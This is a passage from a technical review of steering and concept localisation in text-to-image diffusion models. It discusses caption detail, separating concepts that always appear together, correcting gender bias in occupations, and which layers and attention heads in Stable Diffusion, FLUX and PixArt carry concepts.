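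*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) offers weaker support. It reports that activations for different artists' styles form separate clusters at all four noise levels it examined. But the direction from one cluster to another could change with the noise level, in which case no single vector would lead from one artist's style to another's at all of them.

Prompt space provides the best argument against this explanation. The text encoding doesn't change from step to step, yet steering failed there too.

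#### The size of the network

The network that Haas and colleagues steered has 512 channels on an 8-by-8 grid at its bottleneck, or 32,768 numbers, four times as many as the small U-Net. *CASL* (2026) used a similar face network with Kwon's method and reports layer widths of 128 to 512 channels, compared with 16 to 128 in the small U-Net. A layer's weight count grows roughly with the square of its width, so the larger network's layers have about 16 to 64 times as many weights.

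The larger network also compresses its pictures more. A 256 by 256 pixel colour picture contains six times as many numbers as that network's bottleneck, while a 64 by 64 pixel picture contains only 1.5 times as many as the smaller network's. It's plausible that stronger compression leads a network to store summaries such as "wearing a hat" at the bottleneck, but Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used only one network size, so their results can't confirm this. The failure with "walking left" in the much larger Stable Diffusion isn't evidence against it, because they steered that model only in prompt space.

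#### The kind of concept

Some concepts may have no direction at the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two face images, features such as gender were swapped but the backgrounds were not. A swap might also leave the colour of a partly hidden shape unchanged. Haas and colleagues also found the main directions harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms, whose pictures are less uniform than centred faces.

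This could help explain the failures with shapes, but it can't explain those with faces, because the larger face model did have directions for hats and gender.

#### The search for the vector

The studies also looked for their vectors in different ways. Haas and colleagues compared faces that had an attribute with faces that lacked it, and could then apply the resulting direction at any strength. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues optimised a vector on pictures of the target alone and stopped after 11 steps. Their search may have missed a usable hat direction in their face model. The number of pictures probably doesn't explain the failure, because they used 100, the same number *CASL* used to train its version of Kwon's method.

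The small face model trained on empty captions would make a good test because, like the larger model, it trained without text. If sorting its outputs with a classifier produced a working hat direction, that would mean the search caused the failure. If it didn't, the network's size or training would be the more likely cause. So far, the caption experiments show that a concept missing from the captions is hard to control through the text encoding. They are much weaker evidence that the concept is missing from the rest of the network.

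### Training on more detailed captions

Developers now deal with words missing from training captions mainly by having another model rewrite the captions. OpenAI popularised this approach with DALL-E 3 in 2023. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues suggested that image models ignored parts of their prompts because the training captions were noisy and inaccurate. They trained a captioning model and used its detailed descriptions to train the image model. According to shreyansh26's *Paper Summary #12* (2024), captions from the web typically omit the position, number, colour and size of objects. *MIRO* (2025) describes synthetic captions as the standard way to make images match their prompts more closely.

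More detailed training captions help, but accurate ones seem to matter more. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) fine-tuned PixArt-α on about 8,000 pictures with human captions, varying how much of each picture the captions described and how many captions contained errors. The table gives scores on a benchmark of colours, shapes, textures and relations between objects.

| Training captions | Colour | Left and right, and similar relations | Average of five tests |
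|---|---|---|---|
| All with errors, general description only | 0.184 | 0.088 | 0.238 |
| All with errors, three regions added | 0.287 | 0.173 | 0.300 |
| All correct, general description only | 0.344 | 0.151 | 0.320 |
| All correct, three regions added | 0.372 | 0.199 | 0.347 |

Correct general captions scored higher on average than captions that contained errors but described nearly three times as many things. Correcting the general captions raised the average by 0.08, while describing three more regions raised it by 0.03 when the captions were correct. But PixArt-α had already trained on detailed captions, so most of the concepts weren't new to it. The experiment can't show how much a model gains when its captions first name a concept.

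In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on the same pictures but varied the mix of long and short synthetic captions. They tested the models on GenEval's short prompts, then on versions that a language model had expanded into paragraphs.

| Share of long captions in training | Short prompts | Short prompts repeated 12 times | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
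| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Training only on long captions gave the best result with expanded prompts and the worst with short ones. Repeating a short prompt 12 times adds no information, yet it raised the score from 0.17 to 0.49. The model could evidently draw many of the things it had failed to draw, but had failed because the prompts were too short compared with its training captions. Detailed captions therefore increase what a model can draw on request, but ordinary prompts may then not show everything it can draw.

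Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues warn, based on the shapes experiment, that a more detailed prompt may not help once a model has been trained. That holds for details the training captions never mentioned, but more detail can help a great deal if the model was trained on long captions.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the choice of captioning model had a large effect on the results. This matters here because a captioning model may consistently leave out some concepts. If its captions never include the direction people are walking, using it to rewrite every caption in a dataset would still leave "walking left" unnamed.

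Detailed captions also have drawbacks. In *How to Train your Text‑to‑Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and Friedrich (2025) generated over 39 million captions for a million pictures and tested the resulting models with prompts at four levels of detail. Dense captions made pictures match their prompts better but could make them less attractive and less varied, while captions of random length gave a better balance. Giving a model quality scores for its training pictures can also improve the match. On GenEval, *MIRO* scored 57 out of 100 with synthetic captions alone and 68 with quality scores added.

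Current models increasingly depend on detailed prompts. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) found that newer image models need very detailed prompts before their pictures are useful for training other systems. *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026) trains a prompt-rewriting model on dense captions of well-designed pictures, partly to make the rewritten prompts resemble Qwen-Image-2.1's training captions. Some of the benefit of rewriting may therefore come from matching the style of the training captions, not just from adding information.

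## Can concepts that always appear together be separated?

Steering can partly separate two concepts that always appeared together in the training pictures, even where prompting fails. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues, who call such concepts "tied", also found that training pictures showing one concept without the other made both easier to reach separately.

### Blue shapes that are always circles

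In the main test, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle, so blue squares and red circles never appeared there. This rule excluded 24 of the 54 combinations. It didn't apply to the front shape, so the training images still included blue squares and red circles at the front, with captions such as "a red triangle behind a blue square".

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues then tried to produce blue squares and triangles at the back, and red and green circles. They averaged the results over six randomly chosen targets. All of these combinations were unseen, although the positions were not.

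Prompting failed to separate the two concepts. Steering in prompt space had moderately high reachability for both kinds of target, and the choice of starting prompt made little difference. Steering at the bottleneck worked best when the starting prompt described the target. As in the scarcity experiment, steering had some help from the target pictures.

### Why blue squares help with red circles

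Pictures with a blue square or triangle at the back were then added. These shapes quickly became easier to reach, much as scarce concepts did once they appeared in about 1% of the pictures. Red and green circles also became easier to reach, although none of the new pictures had a circle at the back.

This is surprising because every circle at the back was still blue, so a network that always drew those circles in blue, whatever the caption said, would have made no mistakes on its training data. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model learns what a circle is partly from shapes that are not circles. Blue squares in the training data are evidence that being blue and being a circle are different things.

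A result about classifiers suggests a more precise explanation. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that each concept makes its own separate contribution to the probability of a picture x:

log p(x | colour, shape) = f(x, colour) + g(x, shape) + constant

The constant doesn't depend on the picture. If this holds, the distribution of red circles follows from three others. Up to a constant,

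log p(red circle) = log p(red square) + log p(blue circle) − log p(blue square)

because the terms for "blue" and "square" cancel. Before the blue squares are added, no sum of this kind works. Every training picture with blue at the back also has a circle there, so any sum contains exactly as much "blue" as "circle", and a red circle needs "circle" without "blue". A single new combination, the blue square, is enough to fix the distributions of red circles, green circles and blue triangles.

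Mahajan and colleagues didn't apply their result to image generators, and a diffusion model may not treat concepts as separate contributions. A simpler possibility is that the model's tendency to draw circles in blue weakened because its training set had fewer blue circles. The total number of training pictures stayed about the same, so adding blue squares and triangles meant removing other pictures, including some blue circles. If all the permitted combinations ended up equally common, the number of blue circles at the back would fall from about 10,800 to 7,700.

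An experiment with ten shapes instead of three could help distinguish these explanations. It would keep the number of blue circles fixed and add the same number of other blue shapes each time, but vary how many kinds of shape were added. If the model learns circles by exclusion, red circles should become easier to reach as the variety increases. If concepts contribute separately, adding only blue squares should help about as much as adding a mixture. If neither helps, the original gain probably came from having fewer blue circles.

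### Red triangles and men in hats

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test with the front shape, which was red if and only if it was a triangle. When they added red circles and squares, reachability for those shapes rose sharply. Triangles in other colours generally became easier to reach too, though the results varied more than in the first test. Steering consistently outperformed prompting at producing these triangles.

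The celebrity-face experiment began with a model trained only on men with hats and women without hats, then added more and more photographs of men without hats. Reachability rose suddenly for men without hats and gradually for women with hats. Steering was consistently better than prompting for women with hats, despite the short optimisation run.

The gradual rise fits the pattern for shapes, since the new photographs showed no women and no hats. But women with hats were the hardest of the four combinations even for models trained on balanced data. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suspect a bias in the photographs that the labels don't capture. Some of the difficulty may therefore be unrelated to the link between gender and hats in the training data.

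### When an unseen combination is hard

Prompting did best when Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed only one exact combination, such as a green triangle behind a blue square, from the training pictures. Steering in prompt space was close behind, while the results of steering at the bottleneck varied with the starting prompt.

When only that target is removed, every pair of concepts in it still appears together somewhere in the training pictures. Green triangles at the back appear in five other combinations, and so do blue squares in front. The tied shapes are different because a blue square at the back requires a pair that never appears in that position in the training pictures.

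In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained a standard diffusion model on celebrity photographs labelled for gender and smiling, leaving out only the smiling men. When they asked the model for a smiling man, only 2.51% of its pictures showed one. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was evidently following the link between gender and smiling in its training data. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) reports that models trained without any blonde women made a similar error, giving them beards.

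Three of the four combinations were present in the test with smiling men, and by Mahajan and colleagues' argument, those three should determine the fourth. The low score therefore suggests that ordinary training doesn't make a network treat concepts as separate contributions, even when the data would allow it.

Gaudi and colleagues tried to correct this by changing the training loss. Written in terms of noise estimates, their extra penalty for two labels a and b is

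‖ε(a, b) − ε(a) − ε(b) + ε(∅)‖²

where ∅ means no label. The penalty is zero when the effect of using both labels equals the sum of their separate effects. It raised the score for smiling men from 2.51% to 8.63%, which is still far below guessing.

The penalty worked better on handwritten digits in ten colours. When every pair of digit and colour occurred in training, the standard model drew both correctly 99.98% of the time, even if some pairs were much rarer than others. When some pairs were missing from training, it drew those correctly only 33% of the time. Gaudi and colleagues also tried adding up the separate effects of the digit and the colour during sampling, which scored 7% on missing pairs without the penalty and 52% with it. Missing pairs therefore did much more harm than rare ones in this test, and retraining with the penalty only partly solved the problem.

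### Objects tied to a position

An object can also be tied to a place in the picture. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, using pairs of small stacked icons, captioned to show which was on top. They tested whether models could draw pairs that weren't in the training data.

Two measures describe the training data. Completeness is the share of concepts that appear in a given position at least once. Balance uses entropy to measure how evenly each concept is split between the positions. An icon scores 1 if it is on top half the time, 0.47 if it is on top 90% of the time, and 0 if it is always on top.

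Models trained on complete and balanced data drew the unseen pairs perfectly, even when the data covered a small share of all possible pairs. If some icons never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and it stayed below 50% when there were few kinds of icon. Increasing the share of possible pairs in the data didn't reliably help. Skewed captions did less damage than skewed pictures. If an icon was usually the subject of the sentence but appeared equally often in both positions, the model generally still learned the task, but took longer.

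The results on photographs are less clear. Chang and colleagues used pictures of 15 household objects placed side by side and kept coverage of the possible pairs between 44% and 50%.

| Objects seen in one position | Objects seen in the other | Balance | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0.63 | 18.8% |
| 80% | 73% | 0.77 | 19.5% |
| 87% | 87% | 0.75 | 25.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 0.73 | 10.2% |
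| 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 28.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 48.6% |

The dataset in the fourth row was complete but gave the worst result, so it doesn't fit what Chang and colleagues call a consistent trend. Balance clearly matters among the complete datasets, but the effect of completeness is hard to see in a collection that started from only 308 photographs. The most common error was drawing the right objects in swapped positions.

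These measures can detect the tie between blue and circle if each coloured shape, such as "blue square", counts as one concept. The tied dataset is then incomplete, because only five of the nine coloured shapes appear at the back. If colours and shapes count separately, the dataset is complete, because every colour and every shape appears both in front and at the back. Its balance is about 0.97, assuming equal numbers of each permitted combination. A developer who checks colours and shapes separately could therefore miss the tie.

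### A rainbow in black and white

Stable Diffusion 1.5 can draw many things in black and white but struggles to draw a rainbow that way. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it was trained on too few black-and-white pictures of rainbows to separate the rainbow from its colours. They optimised a prompt-space vector on 200 greyscale pictures of rainbows, then generated 50 pictures with and without it, using the same random seeds.

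Some of the steered pictures showed the intended arc in shades of grey. In others the rainbow faded along with its colours, or vanished. Some still had a coloured arc, and some looked like black-and-white woodgrain. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model produces woodgrain in place of rainbows because both consist of alternating light and dark bands.

The vanished rainbows show the main risk of steering concepts that always appear together. If the model represents a rainbow largely through its colours, a vector that removes colour will also remove much of the rainbow. This doesn't always happen, since some rainbows remained as greyscale arcs, but there is no count of how often each outcome occurred. A longer optimisation run might have worked better.

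### Occupation and gender

Associations between occupation and gender affect far more users than those between rainbows and colour. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) found systematic gender and ethnicity bias in how five models, including FLUX.1-dev, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6.1, depict occupations.

Newer models aren't always less biased. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. Their classifier labelled 77.0% of the people as men in version 1.5, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in version 3 Medium. In a small comparison on five of the most stereotyped occupations, 68.5% of the people in pictures from OpenAI's GPT-image-1 were men, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. That comparison favours GPT-image-1 because Gupta and Brown chose the occupations on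 which the other models did worst.

The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Gupta and Brown report that at least 76% of the teachers drawn by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were men, while *EquiSteer*, a study of steering, reports 22% for the same model. The two studies used different classifiers and only partly the same prompts. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

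These biases differ from the tied shapes because Stable Diffusion 1.5 can already separate gender from occupation when the prompt mentions both. According to *EquiSteer*, only 0.7% of the nurses it drew for "A photo of a nurse" were men, but a prompt for a male nurse produced one practically every time. Steering is therefore needed only to change the model's default when the prompt leaves gender open.

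#### Steering the default

*EquiSteer* builds on CASteer, the mean-difference method that steers the outputs of cross-attention layers. It computes vectors for "male" and "female" from 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man on a beach" and "a woman on a beach", none of which mentions an occupation. Generation then works as follows:

1. At the first denoising step, measure how strongly one chosen layer's output points along each gender vector. If either value is above a threshold, assume that the prompt specifies a gender and leave the picture alone.
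2. Otherwise, choose "male" or "female" at random with equal probability.
3. At every cross-attention layer and step, remove the part of the activation that lies along either gender vector.
4. Add the vector for the chosen gender, as strongly as it typically appears when a prompt names that gender.

The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures that show the less common gender, with 1,000 pictures per occupation. It also includes a rival method that fine-tunes the model's weights to produce a more balanced mix.

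| Occupation | Less common gender | Original model | Fine-tuning | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Women | 3.0% | 19.0% | 48.3% |
| Doctor | Women | 8.1% | 19.8% | 50.0% |
| Pilot | Women | 15.0% | 26.0% | 41.6% |
| Technician | Women | 0.7% | 16.8% | 37.5% |
| Fashion designer | Men | 7.8% | 16.7% | 50.4% |
| Librarian | Men | 19.4% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Teacher | Men | 22.2% | 23.1% | 42.1% |
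| Nurse | Men | 0.7% | 20.8% | 43.2% |

The average distance from an even split fell from 0.403 to 0.051 with EquiSteer and to 0.264 with fine-tuning. EquiSteer also reduced it from 0.381 to 0.075 in SDXL, and from 0.473 to 0.097 in SANA, a diffusion transformer. Automatic scores for image quality and for how well images matched the prompt barely changed.

Since the vectors came from prompts without occupations, gender must have a fairly similar direction in the activations whether the person is a nurse or is standing on a beach. That is good evidence that the model's representations of gender and occupation are separable. But these comparisons omit the obvious alternative of adding "male" or "female" to the prompt at random. The model reliably draws a male nurse when asked, so this might work just as well for simple prompts.

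The threshold in the first step was essential. Without it, the gap for neutral prompts was 0.095, but prompts that asked for a man produced one only about 73% of the time, compared with over 99% with the threshold. The threshold check applies to the whole picture, so it can't handle a prompt that specifies one person's gender and leaves another's open. For prompts with several people or other complications, the gap in SANA fell only from 0.295 to 0.155.

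EquiSteer also worked less well for some other attributes. For body type, the gap in SDXL fell from 0.317 to 0.220, and 97% of technicians still had an average build. The results for glasses in SANA are contradictory. One table shows the gap falling from 0.234 to 0.175. A more detailed table, using the same classifier, shows it growing by 0.086 on average, with glasses on 97% of librarians and 99% of teachers.

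## Where in the network does steering work?

In the small shapes model, steering works better at the text encoding than at the bottleneck. Larger models have many more places to intervene, and the layers that matter for an artist's style often differ from those that matter for an object. But most of this evidence comes from removing concepts that prompts already produce, so it only indirectly shows where to add a concept that prompts can't produce.

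### Text encoding and bottleneck in the shapes model

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues first compared the two sites in models trained on balanced pictures with full captions, so that flaws in the training data could not affect the result. They always started from the prompt "a green triangle behind a red triangle" and steered towards targets that differed from it by varying numbers of concepts. For example, a blue triangle behind a red triangle needs one change, while a blue circle behind a green square needs four.

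Prompting for the target and steering in prompt space both scored above 0.9. Scores for steering at the bottleneck depended on the target and fell as more concepts had to change. The pattern was the same for celebrity faces when the starting prompt was "a woman wearing a hat". Optimising for only 11 steps could have limited how well the bottleneck vectors worked for faces, but it can't explain the result for shapes, where the search ran for 5,000 steps and the loss had levelled off.

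Steering at the bottleneck worked best when the starting prompt already described the target. This is an easy task with balanced data, because the prompt alone succeeds more than 90% of the time and the vector mainly has to avoid spoiling the picture. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used such prompts in most of their later experiments because bottleneck steering worked best with them. The later comparisons therefore favour the bottleneck, but prompt-space steering still did better when captions left concepts out and when concepts were tied to each other.

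Steering can sometimes work as well from a starting prompt that is nearly right. When few training pictures had a red shape at the back, bottleneck steering towards a red triangle behind a green square worked about equally well from "a red triangle behind a green circle". But this didn't hold when other concepts were scarce.

Among targets that needed the same number of changes, steering at the bottleneck worked better for those with two identical shapes, such as two circles. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, because the pattern appeared in models trained from different random seeds. However, every model started from the same prompt, which also named two identical shapes. Repeating the test with a starting prompt that names a triangle and a square would show whether the pattern comes from the data or the prompt.

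### Why longer vectors steer worse

At the bottleneck, longer vectors (length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) tended to have lower reachability. The final loss predicted reachability poorly, probably because the search uses noisy versions of finished pictures. At step 100 of 1,000, a noisy picture of a red triangle still clearly shows a red triangle, so the network can estimate the noise well without the vector. During generation, the picture starts as pure noise, and the vector has to establish the triangle before any of it is visible. Averaging the loss over all steps can hide how well the vector does this.

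Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from the result on vector length that steering can reach only targets that lie close in the h-space to what the starting prompt already produces. A long vector may also do damage by pushing activations to values that the second half of the network never received in training. Or length may have no effect itself, if targets that require more changes both need longer vectors and are harder to draw.

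Shortening a long vector without changing its direction would help distinguish these explanations. If the pictures improved, the vector's length was harming them. If they moved back towards the starting prompt, steering required that length, and the problem has another cause.

Length is of limited use as a practical test. A user can measure it before generating any pictures, but only after collecting target pictures and running the search. It also predicts nothing in prompt space, which is the better place to steer.

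### Why the bottleneck does worse

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap. The text encoding is the same at every denoising step, while the bottleneck's output changes. The two spaces also differ in size, and one may separate concepts better than the other.

The bottleneck vector has 8,192 adjustable numbers and the prompt-space vector has 5,120, so size is unlikely to be the reason, at least if a larger space gives the search more freedom.

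The design of this particular network allows a more exact comparison. Text enters it only in the middle block, and the bottleneck vector goes in just after that block. Let m(x_t, t, E) be the middle block's output for the noisy picture x_t, step t and text encoding E. Steering in prompt space changes this output to m(x_t, t, E + v_p), and steering at the bottleneck changes it to m(x_t, t, E) + v_h. The rest of the network receives exactly the same numbers in both cases if

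v_h = m(x_t, t, E + v_p) − m(x_t, t, E)

So some change at the bottleneck would achieve whatever prompt-space steering achieves at a given step. The shortcut connections don't affect this, because they carry activations from the first half of the network, which the text never reaches. But that change depends on x_t and t, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues add the same v_h to every picture at every step. When steering at the bottleneck does worse, the cause must be that the vector is constant or that the search didn't find the best constant one, not that the concept is unavailable at that depth.

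A constant vector may be a particular handicap in the bottleneck because the shapes appear in different places. The bottleneck is an 8-by-8 grid, and v_h adds the same numbers to a given cell wherever the front shape is forming. In prompt space, one vector can work for many layouts because cross-attention can direct a changed word to wherever the matching shape is forming.

Changing layouts can't be the whole explanation if the face results are reliable, because faces are usually centred and bottleneck steering weakened on them too. The denoising step may also contribute, although Haas and colleagues found bottleneck directions in a larger face model that worked at every step. An experiment with shapes in fixed positions could test this. If bottleneck steering then matched prompt-space steering, changing layouts would be the main problem.

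*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) measured how well the bottleneck (the middle block) of Stable Diffusion 1.4 separates concepts halfway through denoising, using ten concepts and 50 prompt templates in which only the concept word changed. Activations for the same concept formed clusters, and related concepts tended to lie close together, so a vector meant for one concept might steer the image toward a similar one. The test covered only one layer at one step, and without the same measurement on the text encoding, we can't say which of the two separates concepts better.

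#### The claim about stages

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that one constant vector often works better at one of two neighbouring sites than at the other. This does not support their stronger claim that some concepts are reachable only at certain stages. They tested only these two sites, in a network of 3.7 million parameters, and none in its first half or later in its second half. They steered Stable Diffusion only in prompt space, so they did not compare sites in a large model.

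The equation above is also no longer exact in larger U-Nets, where text enters at many layers. A change at Stable Diffusion's bottleneck can't reproduce what the prompt does in the layers before and after it. The choice of where to steer could therefore matter more in these networks than in the shapes model.

### Layers in Stable Diffusion

Researchers usually find the important layers in a large model by changing their input and checking what disappears from the image. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) did this for several U-Nets in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They gave most cross-attention layers a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and gave a small group of adjacent layers a prompt for an ordinary painting. If the house lost its Van Gogh style, that group controlled the style.

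They repeated this for every group of adjacent layers to find the smallest group that was enough. The table shows the first layer of each group, and the groups contain two to five layers. "Facts" means knowledge such as who the British monarch is.

| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

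In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, objects and styles depend on widely separated parts of the network. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swap and confirmed a change in the expected attribute 92.58% of the time.

OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on Midjourney images, had the same locations as version 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture matters more than the training data. But fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so OpenJourney may have inherited its locations.

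DeepFloyd, another U-Net, did not follow this pattern, so knowing a concept's category was not enough to find its layers. Knowledge of the British monarch depended on layers starting at 6, while knowledge of the president of the United States depended on layers starting at 12, although both are facts of the same kind.

#### Two tests with different answers

Causal tracing, an earlier method, gives different results for the same models. It corrupts the input, restores the original activations at one layer, and tests whether the original image comes back. In the Stable Diffusion models, restoring any one of many U-Net layers could bring a concept back. In SDXL, only about 5% of layers could do so, and in DeepFloyd, no layer had a strong effect.

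The two results may be compatible. Activations at a restored layer include contributions from earlier layers, so many layers may be able to restore a concept even if the text describing it enters at only a few. Causal tracing is arguably more relevant to steering, because it tests whether activations at one layer can produce a concept. By that standard, steering may work at many layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only a few in SDXL. However, tracing restores the exact activations for one picture, which is much easier than finding a single vector that works for every picture.

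Basu and colleagues used the layers they located mainly to edit weights. Changing the key and value weights in those layers removed styles and objects from the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL, and worked better than changing every layer. In DeepFloyd, the edits failed even at the right layers. The researchers attribute this to the text encoder, a T5 network like the one in the shapes model. It spreads information about a concept over several tokens, but their edit used only the last token of the subject. A prompt-space vector has separate numbers for every token, so it shouldn't have this problem.

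They also tried removing styles without changing the weights. They compared prompts with and without an artist's name, found the activations that differed most in the chosen layers, and switched them off during generation. Switching off 50 or 100 out of 1,280 was enough to remove a style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also lowered image quality, perhaps because the same activations help produce other things.

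### Attention heads

Each cross-attention layer has several heads, which compute their attention weights separately. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2025) studies all 128 heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses 34 categories, such as colour, material, animals and furniture, with ten example words for each.

Each head was scored on every category while the model generated 2,100 pictures. At each of 50 denoising steps, the head added one point to the category whose word it connected most strongly to the forming image. A head that kept responding to words like "copper" therefore collected many points for material. Each category ends up with 128 scores, one per head.

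The relevance scores were tested by multiplying the attention weights of selected heads by −2, which reverses the heads' contribution. A copper object no longer looked like copper after the 11 heads most relevant to material were reversed. When the least relevant heads were reversed first, the copper remained visible until 71 had been changed. In SDXL, which has about 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after the 211 heads most relevant to furniture were reversed, but it lasted until 711 were reversed when the test began with the least relevant.

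Average scores over several categories showed the same difference as these individual examples. Each category's scores also stayed similar across denoising steps, so a user could choose heads once and keep them for the whole run.

#### Using the scores to steer

The work on heads goes a step further than most localisation studies, because it uses the locations to bring out a concept as well as to remove one. Stable Diffusion often draws lavender flowers when a prompt uses "lavender" as a colour. To correct this, Park, Ko and colleagues multiply each head's attention to the word by

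r = 2 × (score for colour) − (score for plants)

If a head scores 3 for colour and 1 for plants, r is 5 and the word has a stronger effect in that head. If it scores 0.5 for colour and 2 for plants, r is −1 and the effect reverses. This method changes activations but not weights, so it counts as steering even though it adds no vector.

In ten such cases with ten random seeds each, human judges found the wrong meaning in 63.0% of unsteered pictures and 15.9% of steered ones. This is good evidence that the chosen heads can control which meaning appears. It doesn't show how much the choice of heads matters compared with strengthening the word everywhere, because the reported comparison is only between steering and no steering.

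The method also depends on how the model already responds to the word. Stable Diffusion can already draw lavender-coloured things, and steering only selects that meaning of "lavender" over another. Heads correspond to whole features such as colour, not to values such as red, so the scores alone can't specify a concept. If training never linked a word to the right pixels, as with the words missing from the shapes captions, stronger attention to that word would help little.

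### Blocks in diffusion transformers

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for the important blocks in PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks). They studied six kinds of concepts: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content.

They rank blocks by how much the words for a concept contribute to the image tokens. For text token j and image token i, the contribution in one block is

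c_ij = ‖ Σ_h a_ij^h v_j^h W_o^h ‖

Here a is the attention weight in head h, v is the value computed from the text token, and W_o converts the head's output into a change to the image token. The double bars give the length of the total change. This length is more informative than attention weights alone, because a word can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value is small. They average the length over image tokens, prompts and random seeds, then check the highest-ranked blocks by giving those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman".

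Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, withholding a concept from the highest-ranked blocks removed characters, landmarks and celebrities more effectively than animals. Zarei and colleagues conclude that FLUX represents animals more diffusely. Part of the difference could come from the test, since a neutral prompt may produce the right animal by chance but will hardly ever produce Albert Einstein.

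Concepts of the same kind also differed in how widely they were spread across the network. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a swap in two adjacent layers could remove Van Gogh's style, so how widely a concept is spread can also depend on the model.

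Zarei and colleagues checked the ranking against a search through every set of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best consecutive set lowered a style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. The ranking achieved about 86% of the best consecutive set's reduction and was about 28 times faster than the search. A different set of six blocks might do better than either, because the search covered only consecutive blocks.

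#### Block 18 of FLUX.1

To steer FLUX.1, Butt and colleagues fit curves and lines at block 18, the last of the 19 double-stream blocks (numbered from 0). They chose this block based on the size of the activations and on patching, which means replacing activations and observing the effect on the picture.

They then removed everything that block 18 adds to the image tokens and let the other blocks run as usual. The pictures no longer followed the prompt for hair curliness, facial expression or season. The 38 later blocks still received the text but didn't restore the missing attribute. The information in the image tokens before block 18 was therefore not enough to produce these attributes.

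Their next test is a warning about choosing a site by activation size. In each picture, a few of the 4,096 image positions had activations 120 to 160 times as large as the median. Removing the block's contribution at the largest 1% of positions, about 41 of them, left the attribute unchanged. These positions would still dominate a fit based on squared errors. If 0.5% of positions are 140 times as large as the rest, their share of the total squared size is

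0.005 × 140² / (0.005 × 140² + 0.995) ≈ 0.99

Butt and colleagues therefore left them out when fitting. The same problem could affect the choice of block, because a block may have large activations that contain no information about the concept.

The removal tests show that block 18 is necessary for these attributes, but Butt and colleagues report them only for that block, and removing another might do just as much damage. They fit the steering change at block 18, then adjust it to the size of each block's activations and add it at all 39 blocks from 18 onward. Their results therefore can't show how well steering would work at a single block, or whether another block would do better.

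*SHIFT* also steers FLUX.1, but it changes the text tokens, whereas Butt and colleagues change the image tokens. It changes them as they leave chosen blocks, using separate values for each token, and uses another vector for the pooled summary of the prompt. Steering FLUX.1 therefore involves choosing a stream as well as a depth, and a block that works well for one stream may not work well for the other.

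### From removing a concept to adding one

The best site for removing a concept probably depends on the concept. The relevant layers differ between objects and styles in SDXL, the relevant heads differ between materials and animals in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the number of blocks needed differs between artists' styles in PixArt-α. There is much less evidence for adding a concept, because these studies didn't apply the same steering vector at different layers and measure its success for each concept.

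Being able to remove a concept by changing one layer doesn't mean that changing the same layer can add it. If drawing a beaker depends on ten layers working together, breaking any one of them might remove the beaker, but changing only one might not be enough to produce a beaker where the prompt has failed. A site can also be good for steering without being necessary for prompting, since a vector could introduce a concept by a route the prompt doesn't normally use.

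Swapping prompts is also harder to use on the concepts that most need steering. It can locate Van Gogh's style because the model draws that style when prompted. But if the prompt "yellow strawberry" doesn't make the strawberry yellow, withholding "yellow" from a few layers will change very little. Locating "yellow" with lemons instead assumes that the colour enters at the same layers for both fruits, and the results for DeepFloyd suggest that this assumption can fail.

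Fine-tuning offers some support for reusing a location in this way. To teach PixArt-α a particular dog from a few photographs, Zarei and colleagues found the nine blocks most important for dogs in general and trained only those. This worked better than training all 28 blocks and preserved other breeds better. However, training any nine blocks might have helped, because changing fewer weights leaves more of the original model intact. A comparison with nine randomly chosen blocks would show how much the choice of blocks mattered.

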